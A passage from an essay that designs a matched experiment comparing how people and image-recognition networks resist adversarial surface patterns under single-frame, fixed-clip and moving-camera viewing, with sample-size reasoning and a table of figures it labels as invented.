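Suppose people make 10 dangerous mistakes per million junctions whether or not anyone has altered the sign, while the machine makes 5 per million at normal junctions and fails at every altered sign. The machine still makes fewer dangerous mistakes overall as long as fewer than about 5 junctions in a million have altered signs. But an attacker can choose a junction and make the machine fail there every time by altering its sign, so a safety case would need a separate claim about attacks, with its own evidence.

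### A matched experiment

None of the four tasks separates the effect of better vision from that of better views, but an experiment could do so by varying the views for both people and machines. It might use 40 everyday objects, such as a toy turtle, a baseball and a small road sign. People and machines would watch the same recordings and choose from the same eight labels. These would include the correct label, the attacker's target and look-alikes of both, so that a vague resemblance to the target would not be enough reason to choose it.

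There would be three viewing conditions. In the first, the observer gets a single frame, which people see for 200 milliseconds before a mask. In the second, the observer gets a two-second clip of 60 frames from a fixed camera. In the third, the camera moves around the object for the same two seconds. The object stays still, so for people the fixed clip amounts to a long look at one picture. Any improvement between the single frame and the fixed clip would come from the extra viewing time, and any further improvement would come from the camera's movement.

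The attacker would prepare a separate pattern for each condition, with the same limit on how far the surface colours may change. The pattern for the single frame needs to work from only one position. For the moving clip, the attacker would average over the camera's whole path, as was done over viewpoints for the printed turtle. Each altered surface would have a control with random noise of the same strength and coarseness.

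That makes seven copies of each object: one plain, three altered and three with noise. Every copy would appear in all three viewing conditions, giving 21 combinations. The mismatched combinations would also show whether movement defeats an attacker who expected a single frame.

If people are right about 90% of the time, the experiment would need around 650 answers in each combination for a difference of five percentage points to be three times its standard error. Each person should see each object only once, since someone who has recognised the turtle will recognise it again. With 40 answers from each person, the experiment would need about 340 people if all the answers were independent. Answers from the same person are not independent, so it would need somewhat more.

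The main measure is how much harm an attack does beyond noise:

accuracy with noise − accuracy with the attack.

The experimenters would calculate this for people, for the network under attack, and for a second network that the attacker never used. The second network is the fairer comparison with people, since nobody can compute an attack directly against a brain. At least one machine should combine frames, because a machine that labels each frame separately gains little from a moving camera.

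The invented figures below show two possible outcomes, in percentage points of accuracy lost when the attacker has prepared for the viewing condition.

| Outcome | Observer | One frame | Fixed clip | Moving clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours human sight as the standard | Second network | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Favours human sight as the standard | People | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Favours the charge of unfairness | Second network | 50 | 45 | 8 |
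| Favours the charge of unfairness | People | 35 | 15 | 4 |

In the first outcome, people resist the attack even with a single frame, and the machine fails even with the views that people have. The difference must then lie in how each uses what it sees. In the second outcome, people do badly when they see as little as a machine, and the machine recovers when it sees as much as a person. Either half of the second outcome alone would give some support to the charge that the comparison is unfair.

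A machine might also recover only from attacks designed for a single frame. Movement would then protect it from attackers who hadn't planned for movement, and the usual single-frame test would exaggerate only the danger from those attackers.

The view that the correct answer should be the standard implies nothing about these averages. The relevant measure is how often the machine is right about an object that most people get wrong, which the experimenters can count because the objects are real and the answers are known. If this almost never happens, scoring against people gives nearly the same result as scoring against the truth, but if it happens on 8 objects in 100, scoring against people would count 8 correct answers as errors.

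### What the experiment could not match

No laboratory can give a machine a person's childhood visual experience or remove that experience from the person. If people resisted the attack in all three conditions, the reason might be how the brain works or years of watching things move, and only experiments on training could separate these explanations. The attack also cannot be equally strong against people and machines, even with the second network as the comparison, so a low success rate against people would still be a limited test of human vision.

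Using recordings for both people and machines gives them the same images, but people lose parts of natural viewing, such as the depth they get from two eyes and the ability to step to the side when something looks odd. Experimenters could instead let people walk round the real objects with cameras on their heads, then play each person's recording to the machine. The machine would then get views chosen to suit a person's needs, and it might have learned more from others.
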